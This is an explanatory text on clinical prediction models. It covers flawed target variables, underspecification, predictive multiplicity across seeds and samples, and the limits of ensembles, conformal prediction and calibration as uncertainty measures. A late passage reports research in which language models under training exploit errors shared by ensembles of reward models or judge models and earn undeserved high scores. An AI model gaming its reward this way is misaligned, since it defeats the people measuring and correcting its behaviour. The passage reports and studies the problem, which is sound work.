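A flawed target can be the best one available, especially if data on it are plentiful and its flaws are well understood. A target that is flawed for one purpose may also suit another. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that predicted spending can inform insurance prices and reserves but may be unsuitable on its own for deciding who should get extra care.

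For other purposes, it matters a lot whether the errors are random. If bills were $1,801 too high as often as they were $1,801 too low, regardless of who the patient was, the errors would average out, and a model trained on cost would rank patients correctly given enough data. But a $1,801 shortfall that affects mainly one group doesn't average out, however many patients there are.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defends an imperfect target. The researchers wanted to predict who would become homeless in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and used recorded use of homelessness services, such as emergency shelters, as the target. These records miss people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. But most homeless people in the county use such services at some point, particularly in winter, so the researchers counted any use over 12 months, which always includes a winter. They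 warn that the same target would miss many more people in a warmer place. Their defence is stronger than an appeal to the size of the dataset because it rests on local knowledge that someone can check.

Developers who keep a flawed target can still reduce the harm by choosing inputs carefully. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give the example of arrests, which courts use as a stand-in for crime. If two people have equal arrest records but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. The same person is also more likely to be arrested again. If the area has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime. For linear models, they recommend leaving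 out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the recorded outcome and negatively with the true one, or the reverse.

They tested this idea on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year and selected more Black patients.

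This qualifies the advice in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. The playbook tells developers to focus on the target and warns that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. Even if that is true, the inputs can still affect how many sick patients the model misses.

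Nobody can tell which inputs to drop without some information about the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small group of people, even if the group is too small to train a model on. For example, a hospital could train several models on the costs of 50,000 patients and ask nurses to assess the needs of 500 others. It could then choose the model that gives the highest scores to the patients the nurses consider most in need.

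## Why can models with the same score behave differently?

A hospital can have the right target variable and the right metric and still find several models tied for the best score. It will use only one of them, and the others might have made different predictions for some patients.

### The set of near-optimal models

Ties are rarely exact, so researchers allow a small tolerance. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, count a model as competitive if

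loss on the test set ≤ lowest loss that any model reaches + ε

The models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest loss form a set that many researchers call the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the lowest loss is 0.52 and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.53.

Models in this set may make different mistakes. Suppose two alarms each classify 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. They never disagree if they are wrong about the same 100 patients, but they disagree on 200 if they have no mistakes in common. Predictive multiplicity is this kind of conflict, where a patient's result depends on which of several equally good models the hospital uses.

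A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce different models that get the same score, even with the same training data and the same kind of model. Statisticians had noticed such ties before, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a study from Google, gave the problem this name and looked for it across many applications.

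One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this growth rate. Infections grow by about 10% a day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 5 days, or if β is 0.15 and *D* is 20 days. But in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with 6% of the population infected at once, and the second with 30%. A forecaster who fits the early data perfectly could predict either peak.

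Underspecification differs from the faults in the cost algorithm and the pneumonia model, which any accurate model trained on the same records would share. D'Amour and colleagues call those faults structural failures, and cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the rest of the picture may have lacked, so a model may have needed them to get the best score. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, some of the models with the best score behave well and others badly.

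### How one model gets picked

Suppose an alarm uses two inputs: how low a patient's blood pressure is, and how often nurses measure it. Nurses check sicker patients more often, so in the hospital's records the two rise together. To keep the example simple, suppose they are equal for every patient once the developers have put them on the same scale. The alarm's score is

*w*₁ × low pressure + *w*₂ × frequency

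and the best fit requires only that the two weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give identical predictions. On a new ward where a machine measures everyone's blood pressure every 15 minutes, the alarm with weights of 2 and 0 still works, while the one with weights of 0 and 2 is useless.

The random seed can determine which of these alarms the hospital gets. Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 1 and 1, but weights that start at 1 and −1 end at 2 and 0.

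Hyperparameters can also affect which weights a model learns. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, and a penalty on their squares favours weights of 1 and 1 over 2 and 0, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The architecture can matter too, since a decision tree splits patients on one input at a time and might use only one of the two. In real records, the inputs would differ for a few patients. Those patients would largely determine the weights, so another training sample could give a different alarm.

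Neural networks have further sources of randomness. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) mentions dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Hardware can also add randomness, because parallel calculations may finish in a different order each time.

### Stress tests

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it can't show how the alarms in the example differ. A stress test can reveal the difference because it checks a specific behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test.

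- A stratified test scores the model separately for different groups, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

To look for underspecification, they trained the same model several times, making a small change each time, usually to the random seed. They first confirmed that the ordinary test scores were nearly equal and then ran the stress tests. If every model's score falls by the same amount, the stress-test data are harder for all of them. If the scores spread out, the training procedure doesn't determine the behaviour being tested.

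Their first medical case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The versions' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. The smaller number of images does not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration curves for each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different ones for the new type.

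The second case, a network that classifies skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. Ten versions of the network had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Only one of the four skin types they tested varied significantly more than the shuffled groups (*p* = 0.03, 798 images). If there were no real differences, at least one of four such tests would give a p-value this low about 11% of the time. The researchers describe the result as exploratory.

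The third case was a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It had 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three architectures. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for prevalence.

The stress test measured how much these models relied on hospital routine. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning with a full set of tests, but doctors often order extra measurements at other times, with fewer accompanying tests, for patients they are worried about. The time of a test and the tests ordered with it therefore help predict kidney injury, but another hospital may have different routines. The researchers shifted every patient's record by a fixed number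 of hours, and then also removed the blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

Performance fell and the 15 scores spread out, most of all when the researchers made both changes. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes. Both networks also reversed some of their alert decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times from each other. Even an ideal model might react slightly, because kidney function varies a little over the day and the removed tests carry some medical information. But that doesn't explain why two networks with the same design and data reacted so differently.

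The models didn't need to rely on the clock, since a version without access to the time of day reached the same score in a preliminary experiment. This supports the researchers' main practical suggestion, to add requirements that the score leaves out. Such requirements can rule out badly behaved models with little or no loss of accuracy.

Underspecification also affects linear models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together in clusters, so each model used a different variant from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their scores varied much more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so a developer who picked the best model for British participants would have learned almost nothing about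 how well it would do for the others.

A developer also has to know which behaviours to test. D'Amour and colleagues found that language models' results on different stress tests were mostly only weakly related, so passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass another. Picking the model that does best on a small stress test is another case of selection by a noisy score.

### How many patients are affected?

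D'Amour and colleagues mainly looked at how scores vary, while Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, counted the individual cases that receive conflicting predictions. They used five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each kind, they trained four network architectures 50 times, giving 1,000 models, plus another 500 to study the effect of network size. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

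The researchers compared each model with the most accurate one in its group, and counted the two as different only if the 95% confidence intervals for their accuracies didn't overlap. By this standard, all but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable from the best in their group. The breast ultrasound data include only 78 validation images and 156 test images, so even models whose accuracies differed by as much as 16 percentage points counted as indistinguishable. Within a group, a model's validation score predicted its test score poorly. The seed that the researchers had used to choose the learning rate didn't produce a better model than the other seeds did.

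Comparing intervals is cautious and misses some real differences. Suppose two models classify 900 and 920 of the same 1,000 images correctly. Their intervals overlap, but if the second model corrects 25 of the first one's mistakes and adds only 5 of its own, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. McNemar's test compares models this way, and Lockfisch and colleagues report it as a check. By this test, only 12% of the other models for one architecture on the CT scans were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. This probably overstates the differences, because the best of 50 models owes part of its score to luck. When the researchers instead compared the models with the first one they had trained, 67% were indistinguishable from it. In every group, some models were indistinguishable from the best one.

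The share of images with conflicting predictions ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. An image counts as conflicting if even one of the 50 models predicts differently from the rest, so these shares would probably rise with more models. A hospital deciding between two models would see fewer conflicts, since two randomly chosen models from the same groups gave different predictions for about 0.4% of the blood cell images and 11% of the ultrasound images.

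Lockfisch and colleagues measure how divided the models are about a single image by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen models agree. If 45 of 50 models call a lump benign and 5 call it malignant, that chance is 82%. With only two possible answers, it would still be 49% if the models were evenly split. The researchers therefore rescale the result so that 0 means an even split and 1 means unanimous agreement, which gives this lump 0.64.

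When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when the average of the models' predictions is well calibrated, two networks with different seeds disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. If this held for the two alarms that each misclassify 100 of 1,000 patients, they would disagree on about 100 patients and both misclassify about 50.

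### Do larger networks disagree more?

A larger network can draw more complicated boundaries between healthy and sick patients, so two such networks can differ in more ways. Earlier theoretical work therefore predicted that complex models would disagree more. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this prediction on two versions of one architecture, one with 5.3 million parameters and the other with 19.5 million.

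| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of images on which all 50 models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |
| Retina scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |

Agreement rose clearly only where the larger network was clearly more accurate. The researchers conclude that, among networks this large, size matters mainly because it affects accuracy. The ultrasound result is based on few images, since 12.8% of 156 is only 20.

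The totals also hide changes for individual patients. For the X-rays, accuracy and agreement hardly moved, but about 5% of cases switched between unanimous and disputed. A hospital that upgrades to the larger network might see no change in its statistics, even though some patients who used to get a reliable answer would now get one that depends on the seed.

The models in each group shared the same data, hyperparameters and hardware, so the study probably underestimates how much equally good models can differ. It also didn't examine what doctors would do with the predictions.

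### Letting an ensemble abstain

If the hospital trains several models, it can use their disagreement to decide which cases a doctor should see. Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles of two, five and ten models. Each ensemble gave an answer only when all its models agreed.

Suppose 90% of the possible models classify a scan as benign and 10% classify it as malignant. Two models picked at random then contradict each other 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An ensemble of two models that abstains when its members disagree classifies the scan as benign 81% of the time, classifies it as malignant 1% of the time, and abstains the remaining 18%. Two such ensembles contradict each other only 1.6% of the time. With ten members per ensemble, a contradiction is practically impossible, but each ensemble abstains on this scan 65% of the time.

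In the experiments, too, larger ensembles made predictions for fewer cases, and a larger share of those predictions was correct. Predictions also became more stable in most groups. For one architecture on the retina scans, the share of stable predictions rose from 94.6% for single models to 96.2% for ensembles of ten. For two architectures on breast ultrasound it fell, for one of them from 90.0% to 87.9%. A case could not count as stable if the second ensemble abstained on it, so the share could fall even if the ensembles didn't contradict each other more often.

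Requiring all members to agree is a crude rule, and the researchers expect statistical tests of agreement to work better in practice. Their ensembles still gave wrong answers on some X-rays because all the members misread them.

Averaging the models' predictions produces a prediction for every patient. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds to predict emergency admissions within 30 days, then compared how they ranked patients. The rank correlation averaged 0.931 between two individual networks and rose to 0.980 between averages of several networks. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that if some near-optimal models behave badly in a new setting, averaging them with the others may do worse than carefully choosing one good model.

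Rankings matter when a hospital has only a few places to offer. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues imagined a care manager who contacts the highest-risk patients each month. Changing the random seed barely affected the networks' overall scores, but it changed their lists of top patients, and shorter lists overlapped less. The problem was worst for diabetes admissions, which were extremely rare. For these, the rank correlation was 0.91 between two logistic regressions but only 0.59 between two networks, which means the two networks put about one in five pairs of patients in opposite orders.

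### Models built from different patients

The models in the experiments so far learned from the same patients, but a hospital's dataset is one of many it could have collected. Models trained on different samples can also make conflicting predictions. This source of conflict is separate from underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues define for a fixed dataset, and it is often larger.

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable: its average prediction, the spread of its predictions, its predictions for subgroups and its predictions for individuals. They simulated a population in which half the people have the event, drew 1,000 samples of 100 people each, and used the same method to build a model from each sample.

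The average predicted risk was fairly stable, between 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. The spread of predictions varied more, so many models were badly calibrated. For people with low values of the only useful predictor, the average predicted risk mostly ranged from 10% to 30%. One person with a true risk of about 50% received predictions from 14% to 85%.

Larger samples help at every level, but predictions for individuals need the most data. A common minimum is enough people to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points. For a risk of 50%, this takes 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or 385 people. In the simulation, models trained on different samples of this size were reasonably well calibrated but gave very different predictions for the same person. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for someone with a true risk of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points.

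Developers can't collect 1,000 new datasets, so Riley and Collins recommend a check called the bootstrap. The developers draw patients at random from their own dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a sample of the original size. They rebuild the model from that sample, repeating every step, including the choice of hyperparameters, and use it to predict the risk of every original patient. After at least 200 rounds, they calculate for each patient

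instability = average of |prediction of rebuilt model − prediction of original model|

On the heart attack records mentioned earlier, the average instability of a logistic regression was 0.3 percentage points with 40,830 patients and 3 points with 300. The check measures variation around the original model, so it can't reveal an error that all the rebuilt models share, such as one caused by recruiting the wrong kind of patient.

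The same check shows that hyperparameters affect instability. Riley and Collins built random forests, which average many decision trees, from 752 of these patients. With the software's default settings, which let the trees grow without limit, the average instability was 4.7 points. When they limited the trees to a depth of three, it fell to 1.9. Setting aside 300 of the patients to correct the forest's calibration raised it to 4.5, because fewer patients were left for building the trees.

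Models with similar AUROCs can predict very different risks for the same patient. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) used the bootstrap to repeatedly rebuild a model developed from 500 heart attack patients. The AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the rebuilt models, but the predicted risk for a patient given 20% by the original model ranged from about 0% to 80%. AUROC summarises all pairs of patients, so large changes for individuals can mostly cancel out.

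### Seed or sample?

Miller and Blume compared the two sources by retraining each model 100 times, either on new samples or on the same sample with new seeds. For each patient, they recorded the range containing the middle 95% of predictions. The table gives the average width of this range for simulated patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, using models trained on 500 patients each.

| Model | New training sample | New seed only |
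|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 |
| Logistic regression with squared and combined inputs | 41 points | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 39 points | 11 points |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49 points | 14 points |

All these models were about 73% accurate. The logistic regressions didn't vary with the seed, because their fitting method always finds the same solution for a given sample. The sample had a larger effect on more flexible models, even without randomness in training (second row).

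Miller and Blume call the effects of seed and sample comparable for neural networks, but in this table, changing the seed produces a range little more than a quarter as wide as drawing a new sample does. A hospital that retrains its network with several seeds and finds a range of 14 points could therefore badly underestimate how much the prediction depends on which patients were in its records.

Retrained models can give a patient different predictions without changing the treatment decision. Miller and Blume also measure how often two retrained models put the same patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 60 of 100 models place a patient above the threshold, 48% of pairs disagree. In the heart attack data, the threshold was about 7%, and the networks' predictions varied most for patients at much higher risk. A patient whose predicted risk moves between 30% and 60% gets the same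 treatment, though the doctor may have trouble explaining the prognosis.

### When the test matters more than the model

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers can pay too much attention to differences between models. It reports on networks trained to find abnormalities in endoscopy images of the gut. When the 6,746 images were split at random into training and test sets, the AUROC was 0.994. When the networks were trained on images with the most common pixel dimensions and tested on all the others, it was 0.723. Changing how the data were split thus lowered the AUROC by 0.27 and sensitivity from 95% to 42%.

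In a separate dataset of larynx images, one study compared four architectures on patients whose images had different dimensions from those in the training set. The AUROCs ranged from 0.844 to 0.901, and no difference was statistically significant. The study concludes that honest testing matters more than a slightly better architecture.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The larynx test included only 73 patients, which is too few to rule out an important difference between architectures. In the gut images, the second split changed the type of image but also left only 837 images for training and validation, compared with about 5,400 in the random split. Image dimensions may also be linked to particular devices or parts of the gut. The 0.27 drop reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

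A fall in the average score is also different from underspecification, which would show up as a spread in scores between models that did equally well on the original test. A hospital needs to look for both. If ten models all drop to 0.72 on images from its own equipment, choosing between them won't help, and the hospital needs better training data. If some drop to 0.72 and others stay at 0.95, it can keep one of those at 0.95.

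Abstaining helped only partly in this setting. When the ensemble answered only the quarter of gut images it was most certain about, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. It still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

### Arbitrary treatment or honest doubt?

Lockfisch and colleagues regard conflicting predictions mainly as a threat to patients' rights. If a different seed would have changed a diagnosis, nothing about the patient explains the result. They cite Creel and Hellman's argument that a single arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself unless some other right requires a reason for it. They reply that medical patients do have such rights, including consistent, evidence-based treatment and informed consent. Miller and Blume conclude that when two models are equally accurate, developers should prefer the one with more stable predictions.

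Disagreement between models can also be seen as useful information about how little we can conclude from the data. In their article on the uncertainty of risk estimates, Riley and colleagues recommend reporting a range with each prediction. In their example, a 54-year-old with a brain injury has a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. The risk is high across the whole interval, so the doctor can rely on the prediction. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the doctor and patient might decide to ignore the model.

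The patient groups the researchers consulted generally wanted this information. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. The same person accepted that some patients would rather not know, especially if only one treatment is available.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Fixing the seed would answer the objection to randomness, since every patient would get a repeatable answer. But the hospital would still have no medical reason to choose that seed over another, and the data would support the diagnosis no better than before. The patient benefits when someone notices that the models disagree and acts on it, for example by ordering another test. When a hospital uses one model and reports a single number, nobody can do that, and the charge of arbitrary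 treatment is fair.

Reporting the doubt has its own difficulty, because a narrow range from seeds alone might reassure a doctor who should be worried.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes a method for removing much of the disagreement. Suppose that for 100 similar patients, one model predicts an average risk of 10% and another predicts 30%. If 28 of the patients deteriorate, the first model is wrong about this group, however good its overall score. The method uses validation data to find the pairs of models that disagree most and to identify which model in each pair fits the outcomes worse where they disagree. It then moves that model's predictions towards the outcomes and the average of all the models, and keeps the correction only if the validation data support it.

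In an optional first step, the method treats a recorded outcome as an outlier and changes it if nearly all the models confidently contradict it. That makes sense for a mislabelled image, but it is riskier in medicine because some patients with a 5% risk do die. A hospital that changed those patients' records would train its models to be overconfident.

The corrections also require enough similar patients. Suppose there are only 10 and 2 of them deteriorate. A true risk of 10% would produce that result 19% of the time, and a true risk of 30% would produce it 23% of the time, so the data can't show which model is wrong. A hospital can settle disagreements about common kinds of patient this way, but for rare kinds it has to treat the disagreement as uncertainty about the patient's risk and leave the decision to a doctor.

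## Can estimates of uncertainty reveal that the metric is wrong?

Most estimates of uncertainty can't detect a fault that every model shares, because they measure how much a prediction could have varied. Models that learn from the same target variable can agree because they all learned its faults. If ten such models give a patient nearly the same risk, a doctor may take their agreement as a reason to trust the figure, even if the target variable is faulty.

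### The gap that all the models share

For any one patient, a model's error against the goal has two parts:

error = shared gap + individual deviation

The shared gap is what models trained on the target variable predict on average, minus what the hospital wants to know. The individual deviation is the difference between one model's prediction and that average. Suppose a pneumonia patient would have a 20% risk of dying without intensive care. Because doctors usually send such patients there, models trained on recorded deaths predict 12% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The gap is 8 points, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is

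√(8² + 1²) ≈ 8.1 points

An ensemble shows only the 1-point spread among its models. Averaging its predictions removes the models' individual deviations but leaves the 8-point error they share. More records of the same kind would make the models look more reliable without making them much more accurate, because halving the spread reduces the typical error by less than 1%.

A better formula for the ensemble's uncertainty would not reveal that the target is wrong. Two hospitals could have identical records, even if the recorded outcome is exactly what the doctors want to know at one and 8 points off at the other. Any estimate that uses only the records and the models will be the same at both hospitals, so it can't show which one has the wrong target. Finding that out takes outside information, such as a trial or nurses' assessments of a few hundred patients.

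Ensembles can miss a shared error even when the labels are right. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of networks on data they generated from a known curve that swings up and down quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise. Regularization, which discourages networks from fitting complicated patterns, made all of them miss that part of the curve in the same way. The networks therefore disagreed little, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high because it included the networks' error as if it were noise in the data. A user would have wrongly concluded that the outcome was mostly chance and that more data would not help.

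Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. In their experiment, held-out data would expose the error because the new labels would not fit the smoothed curve. If the target is wrong, however, the held-out labels have the same fault as the training labels, so only expert knowledge could reveal it.

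### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it shows | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | How much predictions vary with the random seed | The training sample and the target |
| Bayesian approximation | Which predictions are plausible given the records | The prior, the kind of model and the target |
| Conformal prediction | A set that contains the recorded label at a chosen rate | That new patients resemble earlier ones, and the target |
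| Calibration | How often the recorded outcome follows a given prediction | That new patients resemble earlier ones, and the target |

A deep ensemble consists of neural networks trained on the same data with different seeds. Jiménez and colleagues compared an ensemble of ten networks with a much larger experiment, in which they drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble captured only the variation due to the seed. Two studies differ on how much this misses, and neither covers the shared gap. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that randomness in training appears to be the larger part of epistemic uncertainty, whereas Miller and Blume's networks varied far more with the sample than with the seed.

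Bayesian methods start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's possible parameters, and update it with the data. The prediction is an average over the parameters that remain plausible. Exact calculation is impractical for neural networks, so developers use approximations. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, warn that one popular approximation, variational inference, underestimates the remaining uncertainty. Even an exact calculation would measure only uncertainty about the recorded outcome. For example, adding records to a Bayesian model of next year's costs reduces its uncertainty about costs but not about who is ill.

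Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose developers set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses and note the probability the model gave to each recorded diagnosis. For a 90% guarantee, they take the tenth-lowest of these as a cut-off. For each new patient, they list every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the new patients come from the same population, the list will contain the recorded diagnosis at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though its lists will be long.

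The 90% rate is an average over patients. If a tenth of patients have asthma, the lists could reach that rate while missing the right label for every patient with asthma. Kompa and colleagues compare this to telling a cancer patient the average survival rate instead of the rate for patients with similar characteristics. They note that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual without further assumptions.

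The guarantee also applies only to the recorded label. If that label differs from the patient's true condition in 20% of cases, a list that contains the recorded label 90% of the time could contain the true condition anywhere from 70% to 100% of the time. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured a similar shortfall for skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagreed. They calibrated lists to the diagnosis with the most support, as is standard, with a target rate of 72%. The lists fell about 10 percentage points short when compared with the dermatologists' individual opinions.

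Stutz and colleagues turn the experts' opinions into probabilities. If six of ten dermatologists diagnose eczema and four diagnose psoriasis, the method repeatedly draws a label for the case, choosing eczema 60% of the time, and sets the cut-off using all the draws. In the study, each dermatologist could rank several conditions. A ranking with one condition first and two tied for second gives weights of 1, ¼ and ¼, or probabilities of 67%, 17% and 17%. This corrects the mismatch with the experts' opinions but not with the patients' actual conditions, and they say that no method can guarantee a match with the actual conditions without data on them.

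Calibration has the same limit. The cost algorithm was about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients, but only for costs. Lechuga López and colleagues count inadequate metrics among the sources of uncertainty, but the methods they list for evaluating a model (calibration measures, entropy and confidence intervals) don't compare the metric with the goal.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

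Disagreement between models can still reveal a lot about their errors on the recorded label. Two networks with different seeds tend to disagree about as often as either one is wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) measured this with pairs of networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Networks that differed only in their starting weights misclassified 33.7% of the test images and disagreed on 30.7%. For networks trained on different images, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

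Counting disagreements doesn't require labels, so a hospital could run two alarms on this week's patients and estimate the error rate before anyone knows the outcomes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Take all the patients whom 70% of the models classify as high-risk. Two randomly chosen models disagree about such a patient 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these patients have the event, and the 30% of models that call them low-risk are wrong. The other 30% of patients don't have the event, and 70% of the models are wrong about them. The error rate is therefore

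0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

If only 40% of these patients have the event, the error rate is 54%, but the models still disagree 42% of the time. More generally, Jiang and colleagues show that the difference between the error and disagreement rates can't exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. For the networks with different starting weights, this limit was about 10 points and the actual difference was 3.

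But checking calibration requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the approach circular. It also finds that ensembles are less well calibrated on cases where their members disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable where a hospital would need it most. Agreement can also match accuracy without calibration, as *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows with an example of four data points. But the match then depends on how the models' mistakes happen to overlap, and checking that also requires labels.

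Even when the method works, it estimates errors against the recorded label. Suppose two models that predict high costs are each wrong about costs for 10% of patients and disagree with each other on 10%. If high cost and high need differ for 20% of patients, each model's error rate against need could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, but the disagreement would still be 10%. The proof would also hold for need if the ensemble were calibrated to need, but the hospital doesn't know whether it is.

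The same problem limits the use of ensembles to choose cases for human review. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) send a case to an expert if the ensemble's prediction is close to the cut-off or changes too much when they alter the input slightly. This let through far fewer wrong predictions than checking a single model, with a moderate increase in the number of reviews. They warn that models can agree and all be wrong, as Lockfisch and colleagues saw on some chest X-rays. In the pneumonia example, models would consistently give patients with asthma a low risk, so an expert might never review their cases.

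### More varied models

A hospital might hope to expose the shared gap by making its models more varied. Researchers have tried this with the reward models that score a language model's answers during tuning. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging enough reward models gives the same result as tuning on the true reward, provided that the reward models' errors have no common bias. The language model can still exploit any errors that the reward models share.

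*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that using ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of reward errors but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had different seeds from pretraining, the first stage of training, did better than those whose members had different seeds only in the last stage.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models from different developers judged each answer, and the reward was their average score. The reward became less erratic, but the model in training still found answers that earned undeserved high scores from the whole group. One of the four judges was the model in training, so the judges were less independent than they could have been. Still, the result suggests that different designs are not enough if every judge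 is meant to measure the same thing from similar evidence.

### Varying the target

If every model in an ensemble has the same target, a fault in that target can't show up as disagreement between the models, but some of the fault can show up if their targets differ. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to measure how much the choice of target matters when a programme has a fixed number of places.

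They train one model for each target, put the predictions on a common scale, and combine them:

score = *w*₁ × prediction 1 + *w*₂ × prediction 2 + … + *w*ₖ × prediction *k*

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A patient's selection is ambiguous if one choice of weights would give the patient a place and another would not. The multi-target ambiguity is the share of all patients whose selection is ambiguous.

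Suppose three patients compete for one place, and the numbers show how far each is above average, in standard deviations.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Patient A gets the place if only cost counts, patient C if only illness counts, and patient B if the two count equally. All three selections are ambiguous, but comparing only the cost list with the illness list would have missed B. The researchers therefore solve an optimization problem for each patient to find the highest and lowest rank that any weights could produce.

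They applied the method to the synthetic version of the data from the study of the cost algorithm, with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses as targets. Reweighting the three targets could change nearly 5% of selections. By comparison, switching between near-optimal models of a single target could change just over 1% of selections when the target was chronic illnesses and just over 2% when it was total costs.

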